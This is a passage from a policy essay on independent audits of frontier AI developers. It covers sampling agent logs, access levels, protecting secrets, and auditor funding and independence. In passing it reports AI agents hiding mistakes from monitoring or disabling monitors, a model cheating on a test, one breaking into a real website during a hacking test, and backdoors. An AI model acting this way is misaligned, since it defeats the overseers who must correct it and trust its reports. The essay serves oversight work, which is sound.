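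The protocol should also say what happens if the auditor finds a fault. If the fault is an agent disabling a monitor, its cause matters far more than its frequency, and the auditor should be free to investigate. The parties may be tempted to treat such a fault as minor because one fault in 3,000 records raises the upper bound on the fault rate only from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

#### When the developer picks the records

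The 3/*n* rule works only if every record has the same chance of selection. Suppose a developer has a million records and 1% of them contain a fault. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 faulty records and would almost never be clean. But a developer who chose the sample could hand over 3,000 clean records. The auditor would find no faults and report an upper bound of 0.1% on the fault rate, when the true rate is ten times higher.

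This can happen without dishonesty. An engineer asked for "typical" sessions will probably leave out the ones that crashed. The developer may also withhold records for good reasons, such as customers' privacy. If it withholds 5% of them and the auditor finds nothing in 3,000 of the rest, the upper bound on the share of all records that are faulty is about 5.1%, since every withheld record could be faulty. The auditor can report that figure or limit its conclusion to the records it could have picked.

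In a better procedure, the developer gives the auditor a numbered list of all the records before either side knows which ones the auditor will read. The auditor then draws the numbers and checks the length of the list against something the developer can't easily change, such as a cloud provider's bills. Brundage and colleagues say that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

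To support a claim about a whole quarter, the auditor has to sample from the whole quarter. Reading all the logs from one randomly chosen week would miss a fault confined to a different week, however many records the auditor read. It is still a good way to catch a developer that behaves well only during audits.

Even a perfect sample can't show that something never happens. If a developer's agents run 1.2 million sessions in a quarter, an upper bound of 0.2% still allows for up to 2,400 bad ones, and a single session might be enough for a catastrophe. A sample also doesn't show how well the monitoring works, because the agents may not have hidden many mistakes that quarter. To measure what share of attempts to hide mistakes the monitoring catches, the auditor has to stage some, as METR did at Anthropic.

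### Wording the conclusion

An auditor that has done all this carefully can still spoil it with a sentence such as "we found the monitoring to be effective". The wording should give the claim, the method and the result, then say what the auditor took on trust and what it left out. For a test of what a model can do, the conclusion might read:

> Over four weeks, Model A completed 3 of our 10 hacking tasks with its safeguards off. Its score was still rising at the largest budget we tried, so a determined attacker may achieve more. We did not test the developer's other models. (AAL-1)

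For the claim about monitoring, it might read:

> The developer claims that from 1 July to 30 September 2026, fewer than 1 in 500 of the internal sessions that its monitoring passed as clean contained a mistake that an AI agent had hidden. The claim covers agents running on Models A and B.
>
> We drew 3,000 sessions at random from the developer's list of 1.2 million and found no hidden mistakes. Our reviewers spotted 20 of the 40 examples that we had planted. If they spot real ones equally often, the result supports the claim at 95% confidence, but as many as 2,400 sessions could still contain a hidden mistake.
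>
> We took it on trust that the list was complete and the logs were genuine. We did not measure what share of hidden mistakes the monitoring catches, and we did not examine other models or use by customers. This conclusion lapses if the developer changes either model, the agents' permissions or the monitoring. (AAL-2)

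## Giving auditors access while protecting secrets

How much an auditor has to take on trust depends mostly on what the developer lets it see. Some safety evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a plan to show evaluators much more than the public sees and let them report their evidence and conclusions. The protocol's drafter then has to decide which secrets the auditor needs to test a claim, and how to stop them from leaking.

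### What each kind of access reveals

The kinds of access below are ordered roughly from least to most sensitive, but an auditor can skip some of them. For example, an auditor checking whether monitoring catches hidden mistakes needs logs far more than it needs the model's internals.

An auditor using the public product can find any failure that an ordinary customer could, such as harmful advice or a trick that gets past the filters. This adds little to the risk the developer already takes with every customer. But the filters hide what the model could do without them, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. Limits on the number of queries can also leave too few results for firm statistics.

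Auditors can find dangerous abilities that refusals conceal by testing a model without safeguards. If the public model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, auditors can't tell whether it is able to, but testing a version without safety training will often settle the question. Testing both versions also shows how much protection the safeguards add. A developer that shares the version without safeguards risks misuse by someone on the auditor's team or by a thief who steals the team's login. Any test of hacking skills can also go wrong by accident. In one outside test that OpenAI describes, a configuration error connected the test environment to the internet, and the model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name.

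Reasoning text can show why a model failed a test. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong may not know the answer or may have decided to hide it, and the wrong answer looks the same either way. The reasoning can also show that the model suspects it is being tested, as GPT-5.5's did. But a developer that shares reasoning text with auditors risks giving a rival material for training an imitation of its model.

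A model's internals can reveal things that its reasoning text leaves out. They include its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, which change as it processes each piece of text. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists many methods for studying them. For example, an auditor can nudge the activations in a chosen direction and see how the behaviour changes, or search for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access on a closed model, though Mowshowitz reports that the company Goodfire has since agreed to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The developer risks losing the model itself, since anyone with the weights has a working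 copy.

Partial access to internals can also make ordinary tests more precise. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 short questions correctly. If the auditor collects one answer to each, chance gives the score a standard error of 5 percentage points. To cut the standard error to half a point, the auditor would need 100 answers per question. An auditor that can read the probability the model gives to each possible answer can calculate the average score directly. This works only for short answers. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the same probabilities can help someone work out details of the model's architecture.

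Training records can show where a behaviour came from, and so whether the next model is likely to share it. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, help an auditor find when the behaviour began. OpenAI gave early checkpoints to outside testers of GPT-5. The records can also correct an overestimate of a model's abilities. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many TikZ animals.

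These records are close to a recipe for the developer's models, and they may contain personal data. Bucknall and colleagues add that keeping datasets secret can help a developer defend itself against copyright claims, a reason for secrecy that the developer is unlikely to give openly.

Incident logs record what models did in real use, whether anyone noticed and how long that took. A model with good test results and a clean training history can still have caused trouble inside the company. The logs may also contain customers' data, details of unfixed weaknesses and evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

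Staff interviews can uncover problems that aren't in any record, such as a warning that a manager dismissed or an alarm that engineers have learned to ignore. But the developer can't control everything its employees say, and they may reveal trade secrets that the auditor can't then forget. OpenAI therefore approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. This protects trade secrets but will deter employees who want to report a problem discreetly. A protocol could instead list the subjects that are off limits and let the auditor choose whom to interview.

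### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Developers have most to gain from fewer false alarms, which could delay a release for no reason. To see the effect, take *p* and *d* from the earlier formula for clean reports (the chance of a fault and the chance of detecting it), and let *f* be the chance of a false alarm if there is no fault. Then

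*chance that an alarm is real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Suppose *p* is 20%. If a shallow audit detects 30% of faults and has a 10% chance of a false alarm, only 43% of its alarms are real. If a deeper audit detects 80% of faults and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 80% of its alarms are real. A developer would have good reason to dispute the shallow audit's alarms.

Charnock and colleagues have stronger evidence that greater access helps auditors catch hidden behaviour than that it reduces false alarms. They cite experiments in which access to internals exposed behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. For false alarms, they offer plausible reasoning but no experiments. An auditor with more time can rerun a surprising test, and one with more information is less likely to misread the result.

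They also argue that one kind of access rarely replaces another. An auditor who has read the entire training dataset may still miss a backdoor without access to the model's internals. Similarly, detailed documents are of little use if the auditor has no time to read them.

Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. These levels describe what access the auditor gets, whereas Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit can support. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining exactly what that means. It does recognise three standards, and Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code by matching an access level to each.

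| Access level | What the auditor gets | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and reasoning text, versions without safeguards, checkpoints, basic facts about training, details of the safeguards; at least 20 business days | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also answer probabilities, further training of the model on the auditor's data, and the methods behind the developer's own tests; at least 20 business days | "The state of the art" | Large gains in capability |
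| AL3 | Also full internals, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete reports of the developer's own tests; more than 20 business days | "More innovative" | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers, and they consider AL1 the minimum under the Code. Yet many auditors have had less access than AL1. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute got less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

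Some of AL1 also rests on inference. For example, the Code asks developers to let outsiders study the least restricted version of a model after release, and Charnock and colleagues reason that the same access would be no riskier or costlier before release. That is sensible, but a developer's lawyers could disagree, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

The Code's standard of best practice is also partly circular, because it refers to what developers already accept. If they all give little access, the standard stays low, but a few generous agreements can raise it. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described six weeks on site, and Apollo Research agreed to four months.

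A drafter can use the three levels for a model test, but even AL3 would be too little for a company audit because none of the levels includes staff interviews or full incident logs.

### The RUSI access-risk matrix

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) treat access as a security problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. The participants included evaluators, security specialists and people from AI developers.

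They produced a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Medium means that the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low means that it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| Access | Theft of the model | Copying the developer's methods | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
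|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | Low | None given | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | None given | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals | Medium | None given | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | None given | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | None given | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues identify four patterns. First, every kind of access carries some risk, even querying the model. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models by querying them on a large scale and training on the answers. Second, permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind, so an auditor who only needs to examine them should get read-only access. Third, stolen logins and accounts left open after an audit make every other risk worse, but they are easy to prevent. Fourth,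 training data shows attackers how the developer built the model, while test results show them where it is weak.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They don't measure how often auditors leak anything, and most of the paper's examples don't involve audits. In the closest case, from 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That is a strong reason to keep weights on the developer's own servers, but we can learn little from it about the risk from a supervised auditor. The classification also seems unsettled, since the paper has six kinds of access in its summary, seven in the text and eight in the matrix.

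Google, which supported the project, is audited by outsiders and so has an interest in how dangerous access looks. But Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and for deeper access with better protection, so their conclusions don't obviously favour Google. The matrix covers only the risks of granting access and omits the faults an auditor would miss without that access, so a drafter who relied on the matrix alone would always choose less access.

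### Protecting the developer's secrets

Company devices, restricted teams and separation between rival clients all work today, but most of the cryptographic and hardware methods can't yet support a full audit of a leading model.

#### Company devices on site

The developer gives the auditor a laptop and an account that can open only the files needed for the audit and expires on a set date. The auditor works at the developer's offices, and a log records what the auditor opens. Before any notes leave the building, both sides check them for secrets.

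OpenAI used a version of this in its exercise with METR and Redwood Research in July and August 2026. Each nonprofit sent one researcher, who saw internal code and documents and met some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and kept its devices on the premises.

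In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site audits were the most secure option but not yet feasible, partly because governments might resist international inspections as espionage. They recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. The 2026 exercises have shown that such visits can work.

Working on-site makes an audit somewhat less rigorous. The auditor can't easily use its own software, follow up an idea after leaving or keep evidence in case the developer later disputes a finding. Employees may also speak less freely in front of an escort. A protocol can reduce these problems by having the auditor's tools approved in advance, guaranteeing private interviews and requiring the developer to preserve a sealed copy of the evidence.

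#### Access for part of the team

An auditor can restrict the most sensitive material to a few of its staff. After an exercise in which a METR researcher attacked Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic received a 26-page report. According to METR (2026), only some METR staff received even a redacted version.

Letting only a few of the auditor's staff read the documents limits the damage from a careless employee or a stolen password, but it means fewer colleagues can catch a mistake. If only one person reads them, nobody else at the auditor can tell whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. A sensible minimum would be two readers who write down their conclusions separately before comparing them. The rest of the team can still question the readers about their reasoning without seeing the documents.

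#### Separate teams for rival developers

Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. A confidentiality agreement does little to prevent this, because a researcher who has seen a better way to train a model can't unlearn it.

The auditor can give each developer its own team and storage, and make people wait before they join a rival's team. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Few people can do this work, and waiting periods leave fewer of them available at any time. A researcher who spends four months on each audit and then waits six can audit rival developers only once every ten months.

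Separating the teams also keeps auditors from comparing developers' systems. An auditor who has studied three monitoring systems will notice what a fourth one lacks, much as INPO's visiting inspectors noticed bad habits at other companies' nuclear plants. The audit organization can recover some of this benefit by letting one senior reviewer read every team's findings, but not the code or training methods behind them.

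#### Cryptographic and hardware methods

These methods aim to make a leak technically difficult, so that neither side has to rely on the other's promises. Tlaie and Farrell consider secure enclaves the most promising for protecting the model and the data that go into a test. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look inside. The developer loads its model and the auditor loads its tests, both encrypted. After both sides check that the enclave is running the program they agreed on, the enclave decrypts the model and tests, runs them and releases only the agreed results.

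Bucknall and colleagues describe an early trial that could run only benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the auditor. A score alone can also mislead, which is a bigger problem for rigour. METR could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated because it could examine what the model did. An enclave that released only the final score would have hidden the cheating. The protocol should therefore let the auditor read at least a random sample of the full transcripts.

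Other methods range from simple to highly experimental. The assessments below of enclaves, proofs and encrypted computation date from 2025 and may now be too pessimistic.

| Method | What it does | Usable now? | Cost in rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface | Returns activations or other internals on request, while the weights stay on the developer's servers | Yes | The developer can see the auditor's requests and may insist on approving them |
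| Model fingerprint | Shows whether the model file has changed since the test | Yes | Doesn't cover the filters and tools around the model, and the auditor must trust that customers get the same file |
| Secure enclave | Runs hidden tests on a hidden model | In small trials | The auditor may see only a score |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Lets the developer prove a stated fact about a model without revealing the model | Not at the scale of leading models | Can answer only questions that both sides define precisely in advance |
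| Homomorphic encryption | Computes on data that stays encrypted | No | Leaves little room to explore unexpected results |

A fingerprint is easy to compute and addresses the risk that a developer will submit one model for testing and release another. But encrypted computation can't replace interviews, so anyone investigating a whole company will still have to rely mainly on supervised laptops and on people keeping secrets.

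### When the developer can see the tests

An auditor has secrets of its own, above all the questions in its tests. Bucknall and colleagues call the conflict in both directions a mutual privacy problem. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private and *R* the information it needs from the other. The problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

*P(developer) ∩ R(auditor)* and *P(auditor) ∩ R(developer)*

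An auditor may need training records that the developer wants to keep secret. The developer may also want to monitor the auditor's queries to check that the auditor stays within the agreed limits and protects the model, but this would reveal the test, because the queries contain it.

Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the official US emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and that weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is happening and runs the model itself. It could supply a more cautious version for the test.

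A developer could also try to score well on the auditor's measure without improving the quality it is meant to track. If the developer knows the auditor will count only the share of dangerous requests a filter catches, it can score 100% with a filter that blocks everything. A developer can also spoil a test by accident if it stores the auditor's questions and later trains on its stored data, because the next model may have learned the answers.

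Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' queries. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that a developer had honored it. As a precaution, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept the fully private set off the company's servers.

Measures that protect the developer can make this problem worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions and checking their queries for suspicious patterns. A company laptop makes both easier, so it is the most practical way to protect the developer's secrets, but it is also one of the worst options for protecting the auditor's.

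There is still a case for showing developers the tests. After METR, then under another name, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. This is plausible, since a developer usually knows best how to get the most out of its model. But Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give the auditor more information and access. The auditor might waste some time rediscovering what the developer knows, but its results would be more independent.

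They also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the same organisation.

A simpler compromise is to tell the developer the method but keep some of the questions secret. Suppose an auditor writes 400 dangerous requests and randomly splits them in half. It tests this year's model on the first half and next year's model on both. If next year's model refuses 95% of the old requests but only 80% of the new ones, the gap of 15 percentage points is more than four times its standard error of about 3 points. The most likely explanation is that the old requests influenced the training, whether or not anyone intended it, and the auditor should treat 80% as the better estimate of the model's refusal rate. Once the second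 half has been used, it is no longer secret, so the protocol has to allow for writing new questions before every audit.

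## Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor with full access can still bias its report to please whoever hired it. Under the auditee-pays model, which is standard in accounting and common in AI, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The best evidence on how this affects audits and how to fix them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on at most 15 factories a year, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

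*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone et al., 2013) reports that factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test different rules over two years. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

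- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the fund paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

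Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The figures below follow from the study's estimates:

| Share of pollution readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

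Assuming auditors rarely made the opposite mistake, they reported about 35% of violations under the old rules and about 86% under the new ones. By the earlier formula for counting faults, that gain would make up for losing developers that account for more than half of the risk.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. Those factories faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

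Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee achieves little if a factory can bribe the auditor and nobody repeats the readings, and neither do repeat checks if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to win work. An auditor assigned at random will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. A drafter who copies only the central fund shouldn't expect the same results.

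The larger difficulty in applying the experiment to AI is that these audits were already compulsory. Gujarat could close a factory that failed to submit one, or cut off its water and electricity, and in the year before the experiment it disconnected about a tenth of the factories studied. Even so, about three in ten submitted no audit in a typical year, with no clear difference between the two systems. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a company that is free to refuse would accept an auditor it didn't choose.

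Pollution readings are also easy to check by repeating them, since two people using the same instruments at the same outlet should get similar results. Some parts of an AI audit, such as a scored test or a sample of logs, can be checked the same way. A judgement about whether a company's risk report is candid is much harder to check this way.

### Factory suppliers, credit ratings and Enron

Weaker evidence from other markets supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when they had audited the same factory before, and when they had less training or experience. Who paid was not randomly assigned, so part of the difference associated with payment may come from the kind of factory that pays.

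The finding about repeat visits is a problem for embedded evaluation, because outsiders who stay for months learn the systems better but also become friends with the developer's staff. A protocol can keep the same audit organisation for several years and replace some of its auditors each year.

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two agencies' ratings of the same companies, with one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

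Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in December 2001. Andersen was then convicted of obstructing the investigation and soon collapsed too, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

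Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose the client, but the career of the partner who ran the audit depended largely on Enron. Anyone judging an AI auditor's independence should therefore ask how much both the organisation and the team doing the work depend on the developer.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

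The two companies were already close. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is therefore a customer of the company it will evaluate and earns money by persuading others to use Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could damage Accenture's sales even if Anthropic welcomed the finding.

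That seems a worse conflict of interest than the fee itself. It is also hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the same day, which would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before announcing a similar one with Anthropic. Working with both makes Accenture less likely to favour one developer over the other, but it also gives Accenture a reason to want AI in general to look safe.

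Anthropic doesn't present the arrangement as a model for others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", and reports that Anthropic chose to pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent. Urgency is a fair reason to start before an ideal system exists, but a temporary arrangement worth billions of dollars can give the auditor a financial reason to keep it.

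The agreement isn't exclusive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements. To compare them, Anthropic could give Accenture and a nonprofit the same claim and records, and keep them from conferring until both had written their conclusions. If Accenture regularly found fewer problems, it might be lenient or just less skilled.

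A developer that pays its auditor directly can still adopt parts of the Gujarat system. It can fix the fee before the work starts, give up the right to cancel the contract after a bad finding, and let another organisation repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests. A contract with Accenture could also ensure that no evaluator's pay or promotion depends on sales of Claude. An auditor that wants the next contract would still have a reason to be lenient, so the developer should also commit in advance to letting somebody else choose its next auditor.

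### Other sources of money

METR pays for its own work and, according to The Straits Times, accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. The newspaper also reported that METR was discussing an embedded evaluation at Anthropic on the same basis. An auditor funded this way loses no income when its findings embarrass a developer. Developers also get the audit free, so they have one less reason to refuse.

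An auditor that pays for its own work still depends on donations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the field's needs. Donors may also own shares in AI companies. And the developer still controls the auditor's access.

Tech Policy Press instead proposes a common fund that developers would pay into and that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. Pooling the money breaks the link between a developer's payment and its own audit results. The fund would also be affordable, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit (AAL-3) costs several million dollars a year. The $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest with Accenture would cover audits of twenty developers at $10 million each.

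Control of the fund matters more than its size. If developers choose the fund's managers, they might all prefer lenient auditors, since a scandal at one company hurts the others. The Bangladesh Accord is a better model. Clothing brands paid for the factory inspections but shared control with unions. An AI fund could charge developers in proportion to their spending on computing power and give them a minority of the votes. Developers should also commit their payments several years ahead. Otherwise, the largest contributor could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a report.

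Governments can fund auditors from taxes, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. A public body doesn't depend on developers for income, and it can sometimes see classified threat information that a private auditor can't. But ministers may want a successful AI industry as much as they want safe models, and a new government can cut the body's budget or change its staff.

Insurers have a more direct interest in accurate audits, because they lose money when an auditor misses a fault in a company they cover. The nuclear utilities' mutual insurer, for example, based its premiums partly on INPO's grades. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers may therefore fund checks on ordinary failures well but spend too little on checks for catastrophes.

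For a first agreement, an auditor with its own funding is probably the best choice if one is available, because it requires the least from the developer. A pooled fund is better for a system meant to last, but a single drafter can't create one. The protocol can require the developer to join a fund once there is one that meets stated conditions.

### What counts as an independent auditor

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI or support such work. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. One checklist item is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

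These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest and require little of developers, which helps win their support. They also let readers compare what different auditors have disclosed. Without such disclosure, outsiders have little evidence of an auditor's independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which uses AEF-1 to assess evaluation projects, had to judge independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret.

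The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the rules are far too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how money and staff move between AI companies, charities and members of the forum. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that check on those companies.

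People involved with the forum responded by sending him AEF-1. He answered in December with a list of its gaps, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The table gives his main examples, with repairs that a protocol could adopt:

| Gap in AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The employment question covers only current jobs | A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on its report about four companies, including OpenAI | Disclose all paid work for any AI developer in the past four years |
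| It also leaves out job offers | METR's assessment of Anthropic in November involved someone who was discussing a job there | Disclose job talks at once, and keep that person from approving the conclusions |
| A competitor may control the evaluator | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI | Apply the same limits to a competitor's control as to the developer's |
| Donors need not reveal their stakes in AI companies | An investor in a developer funds the group that evaluates it | Publish major donors' holdings in AI companies |
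| An evaluator may fear losing future access | An evaluator softens a report so that the developer will invite it back | Guarantee access for several years, whatever the auditor finds |

The first two repairs are already ordinary practice in other fields. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American cardiologists who write treatment guidelines may join a discussion if they have ties to a competing product, but they can't vote on the affected recommendations.

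Some of his examples are weaker than they look. His source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR disclosed them even though the checklist question didn't require it. In the Goodfire case, he shows that Anthropic invested, but he acknowledges that the announcements don't establish whether it has any control. AEF-1 would also require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. More generally, a map of connections can show where influence could occur, but not that anyone changed a finding.

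There is also some evidence against capture. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in the month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when the company had most to lose. A captured auditor would avoid publishing such a report, but one report can't rule out capture, because nobody knows what a less connected auditor would have written.

Bak-Coleman expects his critics to reply that donors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the public has to trust the arrangement as well as the individuals. This is a reasonable demand, and METR's own policy contains a good test for it. Staff must write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test can catch ties that aren't on any checklist, such as the sister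 who holds shares in one of Bak-Coleman's imaginary cases. But METR's staff apply it to themselves, and people are bad at judging how their own conflicts look to outsiders, so someone outside the audit organisation should apply it to the most important audits.

The fear of losing access is the hardest of these problems because disclosure doesn't remove it. Every auditor that wants to return has this conflict, including one with no donors and no former employees of the developer. A guarantee of access helps only if it names the systems, staff and number of days, because otherwise the developer could satisfy it with a token visit.

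Developers can also control auditors by means other than money and jobs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an assessment can become less independent or credible if the developer has too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records.

### Independence when experts are scarce

Strict independence rules could leave few qualified auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, that the largest AI companies now want to use. The people who best understand how a leading developer trains its models have usually worked at one, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. A four-year ban on former employees would therefore exclude almost everyone who knows how the current systems work.

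An expert with a conflict of interest can be the better choice if they find enough additional faults to make up for reporting a smaller share of them. Suppose an auditor without ties to the industry finds 40% of the serious faults and reports 95% of those, so that 38% become known. A former employee of the developer who finds 60% would bring more faults to light if they reported more than about 63% of what they found. Auditors reported only about 35% of violations under Gujarat's old rules, and at that rate the former employee would be a poor choice. The former employee would be clearly better at the 86% rate seen under the new rules.

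The two jobs can also go to different people. Former employees can tell the team where to look and which of the developer's explanations are implausible, while colleagues without such ties decide what the evidence supports and sign the report. This resembles the heart specialists' rule, and it keeps more expertise on the team than a ban would. A small auditor may have too few staff for this, but it can borrow a reviewer from another auditor.

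The protocol should restrict auditors' financial stakes in a developer more strictly than their past employment there. Few people have worked on the largest models, but anyone can sell shares, so banning auditors from owning stock in a developer they assess would exclude few experts. Rules on future jobs with the developer should fall between the two in strictness. American accounting law stops a firm from auditing a company for a year if a member of the audit team becomes that company's finance chief. A similar rule for AI would deter developers from hiring their own auditors, but it could also make it harder for nonprofits to recruit, since they can't match the developers' pay.

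### Accreditation and an overseer

An accreditation scheme would check auditors before they can work, and could cover their technical skill, security and rules on conflicts of interest. This could help with buy-in as well as rigour, because a developer might accept an auditor it didn't choose if it knew the auditor could protect its secrets. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

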